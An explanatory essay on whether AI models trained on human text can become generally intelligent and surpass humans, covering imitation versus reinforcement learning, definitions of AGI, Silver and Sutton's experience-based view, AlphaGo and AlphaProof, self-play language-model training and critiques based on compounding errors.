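# Can AI that learned to reason from human records become generally intelligent and surpass humans?

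## What it means to learn reasoning from human records

The strongest large language models, which are computer programs that read and write text, can now prove theorems, write software and pass professional examinations. They acquired much of that ability from proofs, textbooks, code, papers and forum answers in which people recorded their reasoning. Developers first train a model to predict this material, then train it further by rewarding it for correct answers. Researchers disagree about how capable this training can make a model. Some expect models to stop near the level of the people who wrote the records, while others expect them to go well past it and become at least as generally intelligent as a person. Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what the training is and different uses of the words "superhuman" and "general".

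### Predicting the next token

The first stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Given the fragment "This shape is a square, so it has four equal", an untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over tens of thousands of tokens. During pretraining, an algorithm goes through an enormous number of such fragments. Each time, it compares the model's prediction with the token the writer used and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make that token slightly more probable. After training, the model puts nearly all of its probability for the square fragment on "sides" and a little on "angles".

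The size of the error is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that gave "sides" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 on that token; one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. Over a text of *T* tokens the loss is the average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

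Here $x_t$ is the token at position *t* and θ stands for the model's parameters. To generate text, the model draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats.

This formula does not measure whether the text is true. Suppose nine writers in ten complete "seven times eight is" with "fifty-six", and one in ten with "fifty-four". A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33. A model that gives the right answer 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01 has an average loss of 0.47. The second model is better at arithmetic but worse at predicting what the writers wrote, so further training would push it back towards the writers' split between the two answers. In this sense, pretraining is imitation. The formula does not specify what a model has to work out internally to predict well.

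The records used to train AI models are vast, and people did not write all of them. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for the model, which the company released in September 2026. The text includes pages from Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), reference works, scientific and technical material and source code. OpenAI also generated synthetic data with its own earlier models, used specialised models to produce examples of reasoning and coding, and worked with experienced professionals who created samples of knowledge work. The summary does not give the proportions. Earlier language models learned from human text too, so the synthetic data still derives indirectly from human records.

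### Chain of thought and reward

A base model, which has only been pretrained, can answer a question immediately or work towards the answer in writing. Asked for 17 × 24, it might give a number straight away or first write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. These intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. They help because each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so partial results stay available and the model does more computation before it answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) dates the discovery of chain-of-thought prompting to 2022. At that point, users simply asked for the steps, and models produced them by imitating the worked solutions in their training text.

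Reinforcement learning changes the goal of training. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a check scores each attempt, for example by comparing its final answer with the known answer or by running a program's tests. An algorithm then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely, whether or not a person would have written the same steps.

Developers call the result a reasoning model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds puzzles meant to require more than memorisation, reports that base models did poorly on its first puzzle set however much pretraining developers added. They were still doing poorly in March 2026. According to the foundation, language models first made real progress on the set with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering.

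### Three claims

People who argue about the limits of AI often mix up three questions: how far a learner can get by imitation alone, by imitation followed by learning from reward, and with no human data at all. Evidence on one may have very little bearing on the others.

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, collectively called the expert. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. The learner receives pairs of situations and actions and tries to approximate the expert's policy. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis consider it a common confusion to ask how a mimic could outperform its expert. They answer that in general it isn't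 supposed to, because the method aims to replicate behaviour, not to discover better strategies. This objective doesn't prove that a learner can't outperform its expert, and their survey includes exceptions that add some mechanism for correcting a flawed expert.

The economist Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, counts training on answers that paid raters write to order as imitation, because the model still predicts what people would write. He sees training on people's ratings of the model's own answers as different, because the target is then how people judge a response. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced.

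The leading models of late 2026 learned first by imitation and then from reward. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to reason, and that in the process they learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The ARC Prize Foundation describes frontier reasoning models in general in a similar way, and says they work where the base model already has enough knowledge of a field and the field provides an exact signal of correctness. It is still unclear how much starting from human records limits what such models can then discover through reward.

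Learning without human data has its clearest successes in games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, was given the rules of chess and Go but no human games, and became stronger than any human player at both by playing against itself. Cunningham distinguishes self-play from imitation because in self-play the computer observes directly whether it has won. Leading language models, by contrast, all learned from human data.

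This distinction affects what counts as evidence. A proof that a pure imitator cannot beat its teachers would not apply to Astra, which was also trained with rewards. AlphaZero's results show that human records are unnecessary in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, but not that a model that starts from human records will surpass them.

### Four grades of "superhuman"

Beating humans can mean beating the typical person, the crowd, the best individual, or whichever person knows the answer to a given question. Cunningham turns these standards into four grades. Here *a* is the correct answer to a question, *ā* is the system's answer, *â*ᵢ is the answer of person *i* out of *n* people, and *E* is the average over all the questions. The left-hand side is always the system's average squared error, and only the human standard changes.

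| Grade | The system's error is no greater than | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average error of individual people | $E(a-\bar a)^2 \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_i E(a-\hat a_i)^2$ |
| Medium | the error of people's averaged answer | $E(a-\bar a)^2 \le E\left(a-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat a_i\right)^2$ |
| Strong | the error of the best single person | $E(a-\bar a)^2 \le \min_i E(a-\hat a_i)^2$ |
| Super-strong | the error of the best person on each question | $E(a-\bar a)^2 \le E\left(\min_i (a-\hat a_i)^2\right)$ |

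They can differ greatly. For example, suppose a hydrologist and an entomologist each answer one question about rivers and one about beetles, and the correct answer to both questions happens to be 50.

| | Rivers | Beetles | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist | 50 | 54 | 8 |
| Entomologist | 56 | 50 | 18 |
| Their averaged answer | 53 | 52 | 6.5 |
| Better of the two on each question | 50 | 50 | 0 |
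| The system | 53 | 53 | 9 |

The weak standard is the mean of 8 and 18, which is 13. The system's error of 9 is below that, so it is superhuman in the weak sense, but it fails the other three grades. A system off by 2 on each question would have an error of 4. It would pass the weak, medium and strong grades but fail the super-strong one, because for each question, somebody knows the exact answer.

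Cunningham points out that medium and strong can't be ranked in general, despite their names. In the example, the averaged answer (an error of 6.5) is harder to beat than the best individual (an error of 8). But if the entomologist had answered 62 on rivers, the averaged answer would have had an error of 20, and the hydrologist would have been much harder to beat. Averaging can even beat the best person on a given question. If two people guess 47 and 53 and the truth is 50, their average is exactly right even though both of them are wrong.

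Cunningham considers the super-strong grade the interesting one. He thinks imitation can easily reach the other three, and describes five ways an imitator might outdo the people it learned from. But on many tasks nobody could tell whether a system had reached the super-strong grade, because human judgement is the standard of correctness. A sentence, for example, means roughly what people take it to mean. In content moderation, the right answer is typically a majority vote among raters or the considered view of a senior employee. On such tasks a system can beat the average rater by being more consistent, or beat amateurs when experts set the answers, but it cannot be more correct than the judgement that defines the right answer.

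Cunningham argues that image recognition differs from interpreting ordinary sentences, whose meaning can't be checked independently of human judgment. People who label photographs can be wrong about whether one contains a dog. A tester could find out whether a system sees dogs that people miss by taking new photographs, and so knowing what was in front of the camera, or by blurring old ones whose contents are already known. Most benchmarks don't show this because of the way they use human labels.

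### What counts as general intelligence

Almost from the start, the phrase "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has referred both to the breadth of what a system can do and to what it can learn to do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's paper, for a book whose definition included learning to solve problems that were unknown when the system was created.

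Definitions by breadth differ mostly in how much they require. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require only the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They expressly exclude the combined knowledge of all educated people, which would be a superhuman standard. They split cognition into ten areas worth 10 per cent each and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 received full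 marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how hard the generalisation was. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into small games without instructions or a stated goal, and compares how many moves the system and people need.

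The choice between these definitions changes the question about human records. If the test is breadth, a developer could in principle pass it one occupation at a time, by collecting each occupation's records and building checks for its tasks. Success would then depend on how much skilled work people have written down and how much of it anyone can score. Chollet's measure discounts that preparation, since a system with very little intelligence can become highly skilled through enough practice. Under his measure, the question is whether a model that has learned from human records can learn something absent from them as efficiently as a person would.

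The same system can meet one kind of definition and fail the other. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that a system can exceed the educated adult on knowledge-heavy tasks and still score near zero on the novel reasoning that the ARC puzzles isolate. Frontier systems were in that position in March 2026, when they scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but in September OpenAI reported 99.9 per cent for Astra in its launch announcement.

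A high score measures efficient learning only if the tasks are new to the system. The foundation believes that its two earlier puzzle sets have lost some of that novelty. On one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number-to-colour code even though the testers' prompt had not mentioned it, which suggests that similar puzzles were well represented in its training.

Generality and superhuman skill are also separate properties. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems separately on performance and breadth. It places AlphaZero in its top performance class, which requires outperforming every human, but classifies it as narrow. Its "Competent AGI" needs only the median performance of skilled adults, but across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise uses AGI for roughly median human ability and reserves "superintelligence" for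 superhuman ability across virtually all tasks. It adds that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, because current models are superhuman in many respects even though it does not yet count them as general enough.

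## The view that imitating humans cannot lead past them

Some researchers who developed modern reinforcement learning think that AI will have to learn mostly from its own experience to surpass people. The best-known statement of this view is David Silver and Richard Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, from April 2025. Silver led the work on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. Sutton co-founded modern reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

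Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently, and they credit training on human data with the breadth of today's language models, which can write a poem, solve a physics problem and summarise a legal document. But they claim that "this approach in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important subjects. Because of the words "in isolation", the claim does not cover a model that first imitates humans and then learns from reward. Later in the paper, they make the stronger argument that agents trained by reinforcement learning based on human judgements "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge".

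### The case against relying on human data

Silver and Sutton argue that developers have already used, or soon will have used, most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong model in mathematics, coding and science. They say progress from human data alone is demonstrably slowing, but they cite no measurement of it. Developers can make synthetic data, as OpenAI did for Astra, but Silver and Sutton expect a strong model to outgrow any fixed method of making it. They want data that improves as the learner does. Self-play provides this in a game, because the opponent is a copy of the learner and so is always about as strong. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview, Sutton and his former student Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting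 its approximations by checking them against the world.

A shortage of data would slow progress but would not limit AI to the human level, since a better algorithm might get more out of the same text. The argument from discovery is that AI does face such a limit, because new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people now understand, so existing records cannot contain them. That is true by definition, but something absent from the records can still follow from them. For example, probably nobody has written down the product of two randomly chosen thirty-digit numbers, but any arithmetic textbook explains how to calculate it. An unproved theorem may likewise follow from axioms that every mathematics student knows. The argument therefore needs the further premise that a model trained on the records cannot find such consequences, or cannot tell which of its candidates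 are right.

Many developers train models on what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges a model's proposed action without waiting to see what happens. A model trained this way can't discover anything that its raters fail to appreciate. One of their examples is a cake recipe. Suppose a model proposes a conventional recipe and a strange one. An expert who only reads them gives the conventional recipe 7 out of 10 and the strange one 4, while people who eat the cakes give them 7 and 9. Training on the expert's scores makes the model less likely to propose the strange recipe, even though it makes the better cake.

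A grounded reward would come from the people who ate the cake. It is still human feedback, but it measures a consequence. Silver and Sutton also list exam results, resting heart rate, a material's tensile strength and carbon dioxide levels in the air as possible grounded rewards. They say that a small amount of human data may make a large amount of independent learning possible, and they do not ask developers to remove people from training.

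This ceiling is higher than the best that people can do themselves, since raters can recognise answers that are better than their own. It applies only where a person's opinion sets the reward. When the reward depends on a program passing a test or a proof satisfying an automatic checker, a solution can earn it even if no person recognises its merit.

Silver and Sutton's remaining argument is that a model would inherit errors from human thought. An agent that had learned to reason from the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by the spirits in things. One that had learned from the thought of 1,000 years ago might appeal to God, and one that had learned from the thought of 300 years ago might appeal to Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles, and Silver and Sutton argue that an agent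 would have to do the same to avoid becoming "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

The example is persuasive for the earlier periods, when nobody had made the observations that would have overturned the accepted view, but weaker for periods whose records already contained the evidence. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts, and they published the size of the discrepancy decades before Einstein explained it. A sufficiently good reasoner might have made progress toward an explanation from those records alone, though it would still have needed new observations to know that its explanation was right.

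They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. A model can carry out any computation by writing intermediate steps, but a system that learned how to think from experience might find more efficient steps than sentences. This argument about efficiency would hold even if there were no limit to what written reasoning could achieve.

### Discovery needs evaluation

Sutton restated the argument in a talk in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he said discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, meaning that a system has to produce different options, test them and keep using those that work. Evolution, the scientific method and reinforcement learning all do this. He thinks ordinary generative AI produces plenty of variation but lacks evaluation. It may produce something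 new and good, but "if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away and is lost".

A calculation shows how much evaluation can add. Suppose a model writes a correct proof of some unproved statement once in every 1,000 attempts. Someone who asks for one proof has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting a correct one, and may not be able to tell. With an automatic checker and 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of finding at least one correct proof is

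$$1-(1-0.001)^{5000}\approx 0.993$$

The model is the same in both cases. If a developer then trains it on the proof that passed, which is the retention step, it becomes more likely to produce similar proofs on the next problem.

Sutton said that some existing systems are "capable of true creativity and true discovery". He named AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaProof (a DeepMind program that proves theorems), AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins), GT Sophy (which races simulated cars) and Claude Code. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool and runs on a language model that learned from human text. It can write a program, run it, read the errors and try again.

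His claim is therefore narrower than saying that language models cannot discover anything. The Decoder says it applies to models that don't evaluate their own output while running, and adds that language models with search, verifiers, tools or reinforcement learning can become part of real discovery systems. AlphaFold fits the list less well than the others because DeepMind trained it mainly by supervised learning. But its training examples were protein structures that scientists had measured in experiments, so it learned from records of nature rather than of human reasoning.

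Sutton has broader complaints about language models. He told Sequoia Capital that they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he objects that they stop learning once training ends. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he gave continual learning as the reason AI that learns from experience will be much more powerful. A system could meet his conditions for discovery and still stop learning once training ends.

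### Go with and without human games

The main historical evidence comes from the board game Go. Experts had recorded huge numbers of games, and a program can always work out who won. DeepMind's 2016 paper *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* describes how AlphaGo began with imitation. The researchers trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, until it predicted the human player's next move 57 per cent of the time. They then made it play against earlier versions of itself and rewarded it for winning. The resulting network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the network trained only to imitate.

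Another network learned to estimate the probable winner from any position, and a search procedure used both kinds of network to look ahead. This system beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 the following March. The search worked better with moves from the imitation network than with moves from the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. DeepMind's researchers thought this was because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

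AlphaGo Zero used no human games at all. DeepMind's 2017 paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, explains how it learned. A single network looks at a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network, and concentrates on the moves that turn out well. The algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

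$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\ln p_a+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *z* is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), *v* is the network's estimate of that result, $p_a$ is the probability the network gave to move *a*, and $\pi_a$ is the share of the search that went to that move. The last term keeps the parameters θ small.

The middle term is the same cross-entropy used in pretraining, but the target comes from the program's own search instead of a person's choice. Suppose the network gives an unusual move a probability of 2 per cent, but the search finds that it leads to wins and spends 60 per cent of its effort on it. Training raises the move's probability from 2 per cent towards 60, even if no person has ever played it. The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better targets.

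AlphaGo Zero started by playing at random. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days and 4.9 million games against itself it beat that version 100–0. It rediscovered many standard human sequences and came to prefer some variations that people hadn't known.

In the same paper, the researchers tested imitation by training a network of the same design on human games. It correctly predicted about 60 per cent of the moves in games it hadn't seen. It was better than AlphaGo Zero's network at predicting experts' moves, but that did not make it better at Go. AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting its own training.

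The paper rates the successive versions on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

| Version | Learned from human games | Elo rating | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

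AlphaGo Zero differed from AlphaGo Lee in its network design and search, as well as in learning without human games. Supporters of learning from scratch sometimes credit the whole improvement to the removal of human games, as Huang and Lin do in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* when explaining why their firm, Sequoia, invested in Silver's new company. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it shared the new design and search, although it began with human games and used some hand-written features of Go positions. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master and 1,446 above AlphaGo Lee.

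AlphaGo Master also shows that a program can start from human games and still become far better than the people who played them, if it then learns from winning and losing. The Go results strongly support Silver and Sutton's claim about imitation alone, but they give much less support to the idea that starting from human data holds a system back.

### A hundred million proofs

AlphaProof took the same approach to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check each step and show what remains to be proved. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started with around 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. Its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated about 100 million more by interacting with the checker. They consider AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason from rewards for correct answers,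 early signs of the transition they predict.

Silver and Sutton call AlphaProof the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. DeepMind's 2024 announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, reports a combined score of 28 points out of 42 for two programs. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. AlphaProof's 21 points alone would have earned a bronze medal, one point short of silver. People first translated the problems into Lean, and the programs took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

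The thousand-to-one ratio also leaves out much of what people contributed. DeepMind built AlphaProof from a pretrained language model and used another model to translate about a million human-written problems into the formal language Lean for practice. AlphaProof found most of its proofs itself, which is good evidence that a system can go beyond the proofs it starts with. But people had supplied the original problems, Lean, and the text from which the underlying model learned.

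### Closed and open problems

The main objection to learning without human data is that its successes have come where the rules are fixed and the score is exact. Silver and Sutton partly grant this. They list reinforcement learning's successes in backgammon, chess, Go, poker, video games, manipulating a Rubik's cube with a robot hand and cooling data centres, but concede that these agents "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with a single precise reward to open-ended ones in the real world. They say this is why researchers turned to human data, which contains examples of an enormous variety of tasks.

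The gap exists partly because a learner needs some success before it has anything to reinforce. In Go, even two random players finish a game and one of them wins, so AlphaGo Zero received useful information from the beginning. But if a proof takes 20 steps and there are 50 possible steps at each point, a program that chooses at random will find that particular proof about once in 10³⁴ attempts. Learning from human proofs makes the first successes far more likely.

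The same difficulty can arise even in a game with a clear winner. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in the video game StarCraft II, but it first learned from recordings of human games. The game allows so many possible actions that a program starting from random play was unlikely to find good strategies.

Outside games there is often no exact score either. Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that chooses and combines real-world signals according to what the user wants. It might use heart rate, sleep and steps for someone who wants to get fitter, or exam results for someone learning Spanish. If the user is dissatisfied, the function changes. The proposal is a sketch, and the paper contains no experiment that tests it. They admit that people often game the goals they set one another, and that their method would not guarantee a perfect match with what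 the user wants.

Experience in the real world is also slow. AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games to reach its 100–0 result. At one experiment a day, a laboratory would need more than 13,000 years to run that many trials. Parallel experiments and simulation could reduce this time enormously, but simulation requires a simulator accurate enough to learn from. Silver and Sutton themselves say that new drugs will still need long trials, and suggest that such delays might naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

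They expect newer agents to get past these obstacles because such agents can run code, operate a computer as a person does and work with a wide range of real-world signals. Many of those agents run on language models that learned from human text, so the route the 2025 paper describes can start from human data. The paper presents it as a way to combine AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself with the breadth that human data provided.

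### Attempts to do without human data

Researchers have since tried to remove human examples from the reward stage of a language model's training. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), one model sets itself programming puzzles and solves them. It has to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A computer checks each answer by running the code. The model also earns a reward for setting a useful puzzle. If it solves a puzzle in a quarter of its attempts, the reward is 0.75, but a puzzle it always or never solves earns nothing. This keeps the puzzles difficult but possible as the model improves.

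Zhao and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model that had been pretrained mainly on code. After the model practised only on programming puzzles, its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent on mathematics tests. The "zero" in the paper's title means that humans supplied no puzzles or solutions for this last stage of training, but the model had already learned to program from an enormous amount of human code.

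*R-Zero* (Chengsong Huang and colleagues, 2025) also begins with a pretrained model, but splits the work between two copies, one that sets mathematics questions and one that answers them. The researchers sample several answers to each question and treat the most common one as correct, rather than checking answers with a program. The copy that sets the questions is rewarded most when about half of the answers agree. This training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score by 6.5 percentage points on mathematics tests and by 7.5 on general reasoning tests.

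But as the questions became harder, the most common answer became less reliable. It was correct 79 per cent of the time in the first round and 63 per cent in the third. In Silver and Sutton's terms, *Absolute Zero* has a grounded reward, because running a program shows what it does. *R-Zero* rewards answers that match the model's own most common answer, so a mistake that the model makes consistently will count as correct.

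Both papers give results, but neither tests whether a system could acquire general abilities with no human data. Silver left DeepMind to attempt that. Huang and Lin write that his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, will use reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data, hoping to build an agent that rediscovers language, science and mathematics and then goes beyond them. This plan is much more ambitious than his paper with Sutton, which allowed for some human data. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that some of his former colleagues at DeepMind still see a lot of potential in language models, as do many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI.

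Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Three of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Huang and Lin say that Silver "is proving" that agents can develop non-human ways of reasoning purely from an environment, but the only results they describe are from Go.

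Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to pursue a similar aim, as Nichols reported in July 2026 in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. The lab is named after Sutton's design for an agent that begins with no specialist knowledge and never stops learning. According to *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk he gave at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the agent builds its own concepts in five steps. It constructs a feature of its situation, sets itself a task based on that feature, learns a behaviour that achieves the task, learns to predict what the behaviour will lead to, and uses the prediction to plan. A robot might, for example, learn to detect that it is beside a door, practise getting to doors, learn how long this takes and where it ends up, and then treat "go to the door" as a single step in a longer plan.

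Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wants to rework them thoroughly before building on them. According to The Decoder's article *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, the lab eventually wants to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan as events happen while using only 20 watts of power, about as much as a human brain uses. The lab's launch announcement described these aims but included no experimental results.

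## The view that text-trained models lack abilities general intelligence needs

Silver and Sutton's main claim is about surpassing people. Other researchers doubt that training on human text, even when followed by training with rewards, will produce a system as generally capable as one ordinary person. This doubt was common in March 2025, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published its report *Future of AI Research*. In the report's survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates most of the results below. Also, a respondent who took "current approaches" to mean ever-larger base models could have answered "unlikely" and still expected training with rewards to succeed.

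Critics disagree about which abilities text-trained models lack. Yann LeCun thinks the models cannot stay correct through long chains of steps, and François Chollet thinks they rely on practice instead of an ability to learn new things. Ilya Sutskever says they generalise much worse than people do. Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed object that the models stop learning when training ends.

### Errors that compound

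LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025. In March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he explained why he expects language models to go wrong. Every token a model produces has some chance of taking it outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is *e* at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability that a chain of *n* steps contains no error is

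$$P=(1-e)^n$$

A model with an error rate of 1 per cent per step gets through 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004 per cent of the time. These figures are very sensitive to the error rate. The last column below gives the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to half.

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Even chance of success at |
|---|---|---|---|
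| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to argue for the opposite of LeCun's conclusion. Raising accuracy on a single step from 99 to 99.9 per cent lets a model finish tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks tiny on a benchmark. The formula therefore sets a limit on language models only if something stops developers from reducing the error rate.

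LeCun's error-compounding argument also requires that a model never recovers from a mistake. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists its assumptions as a constant error rate, independent errors, and a chain that stays wrong once it has gone wrong. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". A more recent mathematical treatment, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), explicitly rules out recovery by assuming that later tokens never bring an answer closer to the correct one.

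The result is very different if the model can recover from mistakes. Suppose it goes off track on 1 per cent of steps, but once off track has a 20 per cent chance of correcting the mistake at each step. Over a long chain it will be on track about 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) = 95 per cent of the time, however many steps it takes. This calculation applies when only the final answer counts, as it does for a reasoning model that can discard a wrong line and start again, but not when a single error does irreversible damage. Miranda proposes measuring whether a calculation with or without recovery better fits real systems that have an automatic checker, but gives no results.

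Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens are easy. They cite measurements suggesting that only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant context, and propose that most of the errors that matter occur at those tokens. If 90 tokens in a text of 1,000 each carry a 1 per cent risk of error and the rest carry almost none, the chance of getting everything right is about 40 per cent, compared with 0.004 per cent if every token carried a 1 per cent risk. They admit that they haven't fitted this model to data.

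### What happens when simple tasks get longer

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions with a task that requires almost no thought. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. Each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model tested without intermediate reasoning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns.

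These models' errors depended on one another, which made matters worse. The researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones, and the more mistakes the history contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem. A network trained to continue a text will tend to continue a text full of errors with more errors. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that errors on repetitive tasks build up faster than independent errors would, often with a sharp fall in accuracy between 10 and 300 items.

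Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern, or that removing their earlier reasoning from the conversation may have helped. In either case, LeCun's argument applies better to base models than to reasoning models.

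LeCun also complained in 2024 that a language model does the same amount of computation for every token, whether the question is easy, hard or unanswerable. Reasoning models partly address this by writing more before they answer a hard question. In June 2025, Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that this works only up to a point. They gave reasoning models four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023.

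The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that did not reason at length, and tested OpenAI's o3-mini. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better. On moderately difficult ones, the reasoning models did better, and beyond some level of difficulty all of them scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached that level, the reasoning models began to write less, even though most had plenty of tokens left. When given the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at about the same number of disks as without it.

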